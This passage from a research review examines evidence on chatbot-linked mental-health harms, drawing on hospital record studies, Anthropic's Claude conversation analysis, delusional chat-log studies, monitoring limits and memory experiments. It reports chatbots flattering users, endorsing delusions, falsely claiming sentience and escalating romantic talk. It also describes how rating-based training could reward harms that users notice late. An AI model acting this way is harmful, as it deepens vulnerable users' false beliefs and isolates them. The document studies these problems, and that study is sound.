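Østergaard, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings generated with ChatGPT, such as "Chat GTP".

Of 10.7 million notes, 181 contained one of these terms, concerning 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all 181 and agreed that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). They also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

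Only 126 patients, about one in 430, had any note mentioning a chatbot, for good or ill. The patients' median age was 27, and ChatGPT had been available for two and a half years by the end of the search period, so it is unlikely that so few had used it. The notes mostly show how rarely staff wrote about chatbots, and staff who leave out ordinary use are likely to leave out some harmful use as well. The search terms would also have missed a note that named only another product, such as Replika.

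Mentions became more frequent over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that part of the increase is probably due to greater awareness among the staff writing the notes. He also calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". There are very likely more, but we can't estimate how many from the records, and he says clearly that the records don't establish that chatbots made these patients worse.

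### The Vanderbilt records

Bergson and colleagues searched records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering December 2022 to mid-April 2026. They used a wider set of keywords than the Danish team but kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. The study therefore excluded people who had become dependent on a chatbot or held false beliefs but had no such diagnosis.

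Raters sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups. Chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, 17 had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Some patients in the last group had surely never used a chatbot, since people have delusions about technologies they don't use. But others may have used one and never been asked about it. If all 28 had been talking to a chatbot that fed their delusions, the study's main count would double.

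Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 were in a first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients for whom chatbot use was neutral. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Differences in note-taking could also produce some of this pattern. A psychiatrist looking for the cause of a new psychosis may ask about everything that changed recently, while a doctor who has treated someone's schizophrenia for ten years has less reason to ask.

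"First episode" here means the patient's first psychiatric presentation for psychotic symptoms. The term doesn't indicate how long the patient had been having symptoms or whether the chatbot started the illness. Using the roles that Torous and his co-authors proposed, the raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, as the object of the delusion in six and as a catalyst in only three. Most of the patients had previously been in outpatient treatment. In many of these cases, the psychosis may have begun before the chatbot made it worse, so a researcher would need separate dates for the two events.

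Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became known for its sycophancy. But about 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so about 16 cases would fall there if they were spread evenly. The other eight could reflect GPT-4o, growth in chatbot use, or clinicians' growing awareness. The study also dates cases by the clinical notes, so a patient whose trouble began in March 2024 and who reached the hospital in July would count as a case after GPT-4o. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

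One attentive clinician can greatly change a count this small. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises a New York Times survey in which one Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. If all seven are among the 28, one psychologist accounted for a quarter of the cases from an institution that treated more than 200,000 people. In the same survey, a California forensic psychiatrist who had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies reported that chatbots had intensified delusions in two of them. These defendants are very different from ordinary patients, but forensic evaluators also look closely at what a person was thinking and doing.

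### Why the counts are not incidence

Incidence is the number of new cases in a defined population over a defined period. To calculate it for chatbot harm, a researcher would need to know how many people used chatbots, how many of them were harmed, and when each harm began. The hospital studies count patients whether or not they used a chatbot, and they date each case by when the clinical note was written rather than when the harm began.

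This makes the percentages easy to misread. Thirty-eight of 53,974 Danish patients is 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. The Danish figure covers problems ranging from eating disorders to stress over nearly three years, and counting only delusions lowers it to 0.02%. That is fairly close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%, but the two teams used different keywords and case definitions, so the similarity doesn't make either figure more trustworthy.

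Surveys of clinicians yield much larger numbers, partly because they count clinicians instead of patients. Scientific American reports that among psychologists whose patients use AI for therapy or companionship, 15% said that their patients had developed delusional thinking associated with it. If 100 such psychologists had 100 patients each, and 15 of the psychologists had seen a single case, the rate would be 0.15% of patients, still more than ten times the Vanderbilt share. The survey figure is higher partly because these psychologists had patients known to use AI in this way, and they were answering from memory. But they were also asked about the problem directly, while the clinicians who wrote the Vanderbilt notes were not.

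The hospital counts are a reasonable minimum for the number of cases in which a clinician or rater suspected that a chatbot had played a part. Some of those suspicions will be wrong, so the real number of people harmed by chatbots is not necessarily higher than the counts. In Harvard Gazette, Torous describes a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, and who would probably develop the illness even without the chatbot. Six of the Vanderbilt patients were in the category this example illustrates.

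### Whether press coverage inflates the reports

The Human Line data begin on 7 August 2025, the day before the Times published Brooks's story. Nearly everyone in the study could therefore have read about him, or about someone like him, before filling in the form. This could produce false reports. Someone who had a manic episode for other reasons might read about AI delusions, remember using ChatGPT heavily that month, and blame the chatbot. A family may find that explanation easier to accept than a hereditary illness. Torous complains that any case involving AI is now labelled "AI psychosis", and that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or weeks of lost sleep. Au Yeung and colleagues worry that the term is becoming slang for ordinary heavy use.

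The survey can't rule out that some users were already ill before they used a chatbot. Raters coded a suspected first presentation of a new mental illness in 58.9% of second-hand reports, compared with 31.6% of first-hand ones. But the relatives' form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, which more than half of the users reporting on themselves disclosed. The raters also agreed poorly on this item (kappa = 0.35). Reports that a chatbot made a previously healthy person ill should therefore carry less weight than reports that someone became isolated or held strange beliefs.

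But people also reinterpret the past correctly. About six months after leaving hospital, the Danish man who had mentioned ChatGPT to emergency staff read a newspaper article about AI and delusions, which said the paper could not find any Danish cases. He contacted the journalist. The article had prompted him to reinterpret his illness, and his chat log supported him by showing that ChatGPT had repeatedly endorsed his delusions. Jim also became confident of the connection only after a news item led him to the Human Line. The evidence in his case is weaker because it depends on his recollection that he had suspected Grok at the time, though his doctors now agree with him.

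Telling a correct relabelling from a mistaken one requires evidence from before the coverage, such as a chat log, a clinical note or a worried text message. The last notes in the Danish record study date from eight weeks before the Times article about Brooks, so that article cannot have prompted any of the 38 cases. Earlier stories may have influenced a few of the later notes, but clinicians were recording apparent harm before the heaviest publicity. The Vanderbilt notes run to April 2026, well into the period of heavy coverage, so publicity could have influenced them.

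Publicity also changes when reports arrive. If ten people whose troubles began in ten different months read the same article and report them in the same week, a chart of reports by arrival date will look like a sudden outbreak. The Human Line had collected 376 self-reported cases by April 2026, according to Pulitzer Center, but the growth in that number doesn't show whether harm was becoming more common, because more people had also heard of the group.

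Sorting the reports by onset, as Morrin and colleagues did, largely removes this problem if people remember the month correctly. Publicity may distort their memory too. Someone who has read that ChatGPT behaved badly in April 2025 may come to believe their own trouble started then, even though their first strange conversation was in February. Their chat log would show the correct date, if they still have it.

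## What chat logs show about users' awareness

Companies hold far more chat logs than researchers could collect from volunteers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

### A week of Claude conversations

Language models read the chat logs through Clio, a tool for studying conversations without exposing individual users. A small model first discarded conversations where harm was hardly relevant, such as requests for technical help, and those where the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe" and described what the user and the chatbot had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers worked from the rates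 and summaries.

The rates are approximate. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" counts as a match. The first filter also lost about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through.

Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts her beliefs. It could lead her to rank economic need above the forest when she cares more about the forest, which distorts her value judgment. Or it could write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view, which distorts her action.

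The study mostly measured the potential for harm, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their illness. The potential for harm exists even if the doctor never abuses that control. They counted harm as actual only when the text contained signs of it, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message.

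| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm | Ratings where harm seemed actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 0.048% of conversations | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% | Below average |

The rates of severe cases in Anthropic's summary are all below one in a thousand conversations. Because these rates count conversations, a user who returns to the same delusion in 50 conversations is counted 50 times. The severe rate for beliefs is 0.076%, which would mean about 76,000 severe conversations a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. This rate is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by chance, since OpenAI counted users.

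Most of the belief cases were probably far from psychosis. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common subject in the 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs was what another person thought or felt, for example that a partner was "clearly a narcissist". The chatbot usually agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, and seldom invented facts. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew as the user built on each confirmation. Users rarely tested the belief. A false belief about a partner may never bring anyone to a clinic, and the chatbot has just discredited the partner, who is best placed to correct it.

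### Continued belief and instant regret

In one group of about 50 conversations, users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Some thought that intelligence agencies were watching them, others that a dead person was alive and stalking them. They thanked Claude with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Some had ended relationships, lost money or prepared public announcements. Most users still expressed these beliefs, and few expressed regret. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the users had not recognised the distortion.

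A second group of about 50 users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write, usually to a romantic interest, a former partner or a relative. Many regretted it at once, and some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." The difference is probably that the recipient of a message responds, often within hours, whereas only the chatbot responds to a belief about secret surveillance. A user whose former partner has just blocked them knows that something went wrong.

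The ratings fit this pattern. Users had rated a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when the text showed actual harm to value judgments or actions, but stayed above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs.

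Part of this contrast comes from the method. The classifier treats regret as one sign that an action was harmful, so a user who sent a message that didn't reflect their values but never minded would not be counted. People who express regret would also be expected to leave bad ratings. Gratitude for a revelation is one sign of a false belief, and grateful people leave good ratings. Sharma and colleagues also give no percentage for "most", and they found that the model-written summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. The study therefore doesn't establish what share of deluded users are unaware. It does show that people can act on a false belief, suffer real harm as a result, and still be pleased with the product.

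Sharma and colleagues also note that they could detect actual harm only if the user gave some sign of it within the same conversation. For discovery latency, this is the study's most important limit. The method does not link conversations, so it can't follow a user who recognises the harm in a later one, and it doesn't capture what happens away from the chatbot. Allan Brooks confronted ChatGPT after Gemini had dismissed his discovery, so a classifier could have detected his realisation in that exchange. James recognised his delusion while reading a newspaper and told his friends, so a study like this one would have recorded only his continued belief. Sharma and colleagues therefore call their rates of actual harm a likely lower bound. They also warn against reading much into the absence of distorted value judgments, since a person can drift from their own values for years before noticing.

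### What ratings teach a chatbot

Ratings like these can shape the next model. Developers commonly train a "preference model" to predict which of several answers people will like, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. This works if people can tell at the time whether an answer was good for them. If a user gives an answer a thumbs up during a delusion and recognises the delusion only months later, the later judgment never reaches the training data.

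Tuning a chatbot on raw ratings would have a worse effect than random error. The chatbot would learn to avoid harms that users regret immediately, because users give those a thumbs down. It would not learn to avoid harms that users notice late, and might be rewarded for them. A developer would see satisfaction scores rise as the quickly noticed harms disappeared, while the harms that users take longest to notice remained.

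Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, also favoured distorting ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into distorting replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model select the best answer from larger and larger sets. The share of distorting answers among its selections changed little as the sets grew. The preference model evidently didn't favour such answers, as users' ratings suggest users do, but it didn't reduce them either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

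The thumbs data are also weak because few users leave ratings, those who do may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more candid answer in the same conversation. Experiments can make that comparison. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants trusted a sycophantic model's competence and integrity significantly more than the alternative's. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot at 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one at 4.47. An ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones on respect, satisfaction or trust. This suggests that users may penalise candour more than they reward extra flattery. The odds of a user becoming less confident were also about five times as high with the objective chatbot as with the ordinary one.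 For someone with a false belief, losing confidence could be the first step towards recognising it, but it may also lead them to rate the chatbot lower.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warning users about flattery changed how they saw the chatbot but not how it affected their judgment. The researchers measured influence partly by asking participants whether they had been in the right in a conflict and whether they meant to apologise. Warnings may therefore not make users' ratings a better guide to harm, since the ratings could change while the harm stayed the same.

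### Nineteen people who reported harm

The Claude study was broad but analyzed each conversation separately. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the chat histories of 19 people in depth. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. For the 11 users whose messages were dated, the logs covered between 346 and 1,006 days.

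The team defined 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do and had a language model apply them to every message. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages by one count and more than 80% by another. Sycophancy here includes restating what the user has just said, which good listeners also do, so a narrower code is more informative. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. They misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%, for example by claiming emotions. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

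Moore and colleagues estimated how many more messages would follow each message, allowing for how far into the conversation it came. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a chatbot claimed sentience, it was more than 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

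Moore and colleagues say that this is a correlation. A declaration of love may keep a user talking, but a user who is already absorbed will talk longer and draw more declarations from the chatbot. Either way, the user spends that time with the chatbot instead of with people who might object.

The 19 users are also an unusual group. They came through a survey about chatbot harm, the Human Line Project or journalists, and in nearly every case someone, usually the user, had already noticed that something was wrong. Relatives supplied some of the logs, and one user had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The sample therefore includes hardly anyone who still holds the beliefs from their chats, and it can't show how common such users are. The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so the high rate of sycophancy may be typical of long chats with GPT-4o.

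Researchers could in principle use these logs to answer the question that the Claude study could not, because many of them run from ordinary use through the delusion and possibly into recovery. They could mark the first delusional message, the first doubt and the last sign of belief, and measure the time between them. Moore and colleagues did not set out to do this, and none of their 28 codes marks a user's doubt or recognition. The results might also be hard to interpret, because a user can suspect deception and remain attached to the chatbot. In one message that Moore and colleagues quote, a user has worked out that the chatbot may have lied but stays because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

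### How user and chatbot keep a delusion going

*The Dynamics of Delusion* analyses almost the same logs to see who was influencing whom. The researchers labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and then estimated how earlier delusional messages changed the odds of later ones. For a message from the user, the model is

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂.

Here z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's. Each new delusional message raises its sender's z, which then decays turn by turn. The β values set how strongly each z counts. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

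Immediately after a delusional message, the user influenced the chatbot more strongly (β = 5.68) than the chatbot influenced the user (β = 1.25). But the user's influence halved in less than half a turn, while the chatbot's took about 0.8 of a turn to halve, and after roughly two turns the chatbot's influence was larger. Each side's influence on its own later messages lasted longer, with a half-life of about two and a half turns. New delusional messages came before the effect of earlier ones had worn off, so the chatbot's influence on itself accumulated and, on average, roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional.

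If a user doubts the story for a few messages, the chatbot's replies may draw them back into it. A version of the model in which chatbots echoed users without influencing them fitted the logs much worse.

The evidence does not prove that chatbots cause delusions. The method shows that one side's messages help to predict the other's, but something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could influence both. The labels describe the text of messages, which may not match what users believed, and for about a third of the user messages labelled delusional, most human raters disagreed with the label. The model also leaves out the effect of a chatbot's corrections, which a designer hoping to speed up recognition would most want to know.

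### Could a monitor notice before the user does?

The Claude study has shown that software can find conversations in which the user seems to hold a false belief without realising it. Warning individual users is much harder, because errors that average out in a statistic would mean that some users are warned wrongly and others who need a warning don't get one.

When Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of their logs by hand, human raters agreed with only 19 of the 49 labels the model had applied, and the model had missed six of the 25 that belonged there. The logs came from people known to have had delusions. Real signs are far rarer among ordinary users, so a larger share of the labels would be wrong. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a first filter before human review.

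Raising an alert only when a pattern lasts would reduce false alarms but delay detection. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of healthy users each week. Requiring three flagged weeks in a row would cut this to one in a million if the errors were independent, but they would not be, since a novelist writing about a conscious machine might be flagged every week. The alert would also take three weeks, which would have been too late for Brooks, who recognised his delusion within 18 days. For Chad Nicholls, who believed for six months, it could have come more than five months before he stopped believing. Monitoring would therefore help most in slow cases, provided that the early messages are clear enough to flag, which is uncertain. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated a user sliding into psychosis and found that models varied widely in how late they detected the change.

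Most existing safeguards are not designed to detect delusions that develop gradually. Anthropic says that its work focuses mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs between conversations for a limited period. These cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not normally be created for a user who calmly believes that they have awakened a digital god.

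A correct alert helps only if it reaches someone who will act on it. A user who has rejected a brother's warning may well reject one from the company. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another route, again for self-harm only. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative in advance. If software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and trained staff review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The notification gives the general reason for concern but no details of the chat.

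Extending such a scheme to delusions would lead to earlier disclosure, since a relative would hear of the problem even if the user didn't recognise it. It would also require a company to judge its customers' beliefs and share that judgement with others. *The Dynamics of Delusion* warns that religious, figurative or fictional statements are easy to misclassify, that labels can stigmatise people, and that the same methods could help someone find and exploit vulnerable users. The paper describes its own system as unfit for diagnosis or population screening. Persecutory beliefs pose a particular difficulty because an alert based on private messages would partly confirm a user's belief that they were being watched, which three of the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study held.

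Aggregate monitoring avoids much of this, because a company can learn that a model is doing harm without identifying anyone. It helps the company discover the harm sooner, but does not help users recognize it sooner. It can also be slow, and its results can be hard to interpret. In Claude's feedback data, conversations with the potential for distortion became sharply more common around June 2025, and Sharma and colleagues published the finding in January 2026. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new models, but the researchers could not determine from the logs whether the models caused it, users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people had started leaving ratings.

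## Experiments on noticing one's own change of belief

Software can sometimes detect a change in a user's beliefs that the user has missed. Even healthy people often change their minds and then remember having held the new opinion all along, an error psychologists have studied since about 1970.

### How people remember old opinions

To notice that you have changed your mind, you have to compare what you think now with what you used to think. But people often infer their old opinion from their new one.

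In an experiment reported in 1970, Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own position, which tends to pull the writer's opinion towards the essay. When the students were then asked what they had thought beforehand, their answers resembled their new opinions. *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* (Wood, 1982) describes a general tendency to recall an earlier attitude as similar to the current one, even when the attitude has only just changed.

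Goethals and Reckman (1973) changed opinions through conversation, which is closer to what happens with a chatbot. They asked American high school students whether children should travel by bus to schools in other districts to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, according to the popular account *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, they brought the students back. Each student joined a small discussion group of students who agreed with one another, plus one person the researchers had planted to argue the opposite case. The students tended to move towards that person's view. When they then recalled their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new opinions than to the ones they had first given.

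Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, give the most detailed numbers. At the start of term, American psychology students rated how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited only students with clear views (1 to 3 or 7 to 9) to take part in the experiment. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them read an article of about 1,900 words that argued either for or against spanking. They rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and then tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of term. A second experiment, with another 117 students, used nearly the same design.

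The table gives the average ratings, reversed where necessary so that a low number always means a strong version of the student's original view and 5 means unsure.

| Group | Start of term | After reading | Start of term, as recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, opposing article | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, supporting article | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing article | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
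| Experiment 2, supporting article | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing article changed their views by an average of 1.79 points, but they recalled a starting point only 0.44 points from their new view. They remembered about a quarter of the change. The fraction was the same in the second experiment. These averages can't show whether every student remembered a quarter of the change, or whether a quarter of the students remembered all of it and the rest none.

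Some of the movement was probably not a change of belief. Wolfe and Williams chose students who had given extreme answers, and some of them would have given milder answers on another day. Students who read a supporting article also moved towards the middle, although the article should have made their views more extreme. But random drift doesn't explain why, in the first experiment, students who read an opposing article recalled starting beliefs 1.1 points milder than those who read a supporting one, when the two groups had started almost level.

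Understanding the article didn't seem to help students remember their old belief. Those who recognised more of its sentences, or could answer more questions about it, did no better.

Wolfe and Williams offer two explanations, and both may be true. The new belief comes to mind easily because the student has just been reading about it, whereas the old one may have been a vague feeling that the student turned into a number only to fill in a form. Students may also assume that their opinions are stable and so guess their past view from their present one. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed this in 1989. In his theory, people start from what they think now and adjust it if they expect such views to change.

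People can also report changes that didn't happen. Wolfe and Williams cite studies in which people read arguments on both sides of a controversy and said their views had hardened, but ratings taken before and after mostly showed no hardening. Users asked whether a chatbot has changed them could therefore miss a real change or report one that didn't happen.

### Defending answers they never gave

Choice-blindness experiments test whether people recognise their own opinion minutes after giving it. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes the original version. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and many of them then explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

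*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. Experimenters asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on issues such as whether governments should be allowed to conduct large-scale monitoring of email. Some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants turned the page over. When they turned back, their ratings appeared beside statements that meant the opposite. The experimenter then asked them to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

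Participants missed just over half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. They agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no more likely to notice a reversal than anyone else. A strong opinion on the particular statement helped, but even when people had picked the end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. Those who noticed nearly always assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

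During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers to place them in the opposing political camp, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* reports that opinions were still shifted about a week after people saw false versions of their own answers, most of all among those who had been free to explain the false answer at length. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) also found lasting changes (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*).

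The much larger Argentine study by Rieznik and colleagues suggests that the effect is shallower. Shortly before the 2015 presidential election, they tested 56 people face to face and 3,106 online. The online participants did not correct 55% of the altered answers. They were less confident in altered answers than in real ones, even when they didn't ask to correct them, which suggests that they noticed the change at some level. But the altered answers always landed just past the middle of the scale, so people may have felt less sure of them because they expressed a lukewarm opinion. The researchers also told participants, falsely, that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. None of the 56 changed their voting intention. Online, 5% did, compared with 3.9% in a control group with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

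So people can lose track of what they said about a single issue without changing their loyalties. A chatbot might cause a similar mistake by accident. Suppose a user writes that numbers might have something to do with time, and the chatbot's reply refers to "your theory that numbers create time". If the user doesn't object, they may spend the next hour defending a claim they never made. None of these experiments used a chatbot, so this is an analogy. But the finding that free explanation strengthens the effect is worrying, because talking to a chatbot consists largely of explaining oneself.

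### How small steps could hide a large change

The experiments changed people's beliefs in a single step. The change ought to be harder to notice in a long conversation, which can spread it over hundreds of steps.

Suppose a chatbot's reply makes a user slightly more confident in an idea. If she asks herself whether her reaction was reasonable, she will probably compare her confidence before and after the reply and find only a tiny difference. After the next reply, she compares against this new level. A comparison with last month would show how much her belief has changed, but she has to reconstruct last month's belief from what she believes today, so it seems to her closer to her current belief than it was.

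For example, suppose she starts out 1% confident that her chatbot is conscious, and each reply multiplies the odds by 1.1. Her confidence is 6% after 20 replies, 31% after 40, 75% after 60 and 95% after 80. It passes 99% at reply 97, which is just over three days at 30 replies a day. No single reply raises it by as much as 2.5 percentage points. If she remembered only a quarter of the change, as the students did on average, she would recall having been about 75% confident at the start. Nobody knows whether that fraction holds for such a large change.

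The simulation by Chandra and colleagues uses bigger steps. For a user who trusts the chatbot, each supportive reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, so only 23 such replies would raise her confidence from 1% to above 99%. But her confidence would sometimes jump by ten points, and she might notice that.

Experiments directly support the idea that people reconstruct their past beliefs from their present ones. But the claim that a change of belief is harder to notice when it happens in small steps is an inference, because Bem and McConnell, Goethals and Reckman, and Wolfe and Williams all tested memory after a single episode of persuasion. Real conversations also don't always move in small steps. Allan Brooks, for example, went from a question about pi to a "revolutionary" idea in eight hours.

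### Whether users can spot the flattery

A user wouldn't need to remember what she originally believed if she could tell that the chatbot was flattering her and discount what it said. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026), examines how people judge flattering answers.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. Afterwards, users of the first version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than users of the second, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute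 and read a single reply. The gaps were larger in those experiments, at 1.5 and 2 points.

Participants didn't seem to recognise whether their chatbot was flattering them. An earlier version of the paper reports that they mentioned objectivity about equally often either way. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them but don't know that this is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply swayed them just as much. Participants who saw their adviser as more objective were swayed more.

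*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three further experiments in which people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If people judge bias partly by whether a chatbot agrees with them, their judgment becomes less reliable as their beliefs drift from the truth, because they will see a chatbot that shares a false belief as fair and one that could correct it as biased. This may also partly explain why real users gave good ratings to conversations that had misled them.

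Cheng and colleagues' results don't quite show that people fail to notice their own change of mind. The live-chat participants rated how right they were only after the conversation, and were never asked to recall how right they had felt before it. The experiments also compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of the user, not a neutral one, so part of the difference in ratings may come from criticism lowering people's confidence instead of flattery raising it. The researchers say a neutral chatbot was hard to create because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

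Researchers also dispute how unusual the flattery is. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that online comments and expert advice may be a poor guide to ordinary social life, in which people flatter each other too. In a reply quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), the researchers say that their results held with a different human comparison group, but that advice from close friends might differ in either direction. This matters for recognition because a friend the user consults won't necessarily object, just as Brooks's best friend believed in the discovery too.

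In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, knowing about sycophancy only partly protects even a perfect reasoner. A simulated user who has been warned keeps running estimates of how often the chatbot flatters her and which hypothesis is true. If it flatters her most of the time, she works this out and largely stops learning from it. If it flatters her in between 10% and 50% of its replies, it is still informative enough for her to keep listening, but she can't tell which replies to ignore. Her risk of becoming nearly certain of the false hypothesis then stays significantly higher than with an honest chatbot.

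Making the chatbot truthful doesn't remove the problem. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that reported only true facts but chose the ones that suited the user. For a user who knew about sycophancy, this chatbot was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. They compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor selects evidence.

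The simulated user has a perfect memory and goes wrong only because of the evidence she receives. A real person can also go wrong by misremembering what they used to believe.

### How far the experiments apply to chatbot users

The opinions in these studies were easy to move, sometimes by design. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic because students knew little of the research on it and few were likely to have children. When Rieznik and colleagues asked voters why they hadn't switched candidates, strong feeling was one of the main reasons they gave. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but claims only that this happened "at least momentarily". A user who had long been sure that computers can't be conscious would probably remember having thought so.

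Many users, however, won't have had a firm view on whether a chatbot could love them. Wood suggests that much depends on how easily people recall their earlier attitude and the information behind it. Someone who had never considered the question has little to recall, and may assume they always believed what they believe now.

A bigger difficulty is that many people with AI-associated delusions know that their beliefs have changed. Brooks didn't believe he had always been a mathematical pioneer, and some of the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes. Remembering their old beliefs accurately wouldn't have helped, because they thought they had learned something and the old beliefs now looked like ignorance. A lack of objections explains these cases better than faulty memory does, and so does a lack of insight when the person is ill.

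The memory experiments apply better to harms that develop gradually. A woman who slowly becomes convinced that her partner is a narcissist, or a man who hands over one more decision to the chatbot each week, has no sudden realization to remember. Both can go on assuming they see things much as they always did. To find such harms, a researcher has to measure people's views before they start using the chatbot, not just ask them at the end whether they have changed.

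### Whether a written record corrects the error

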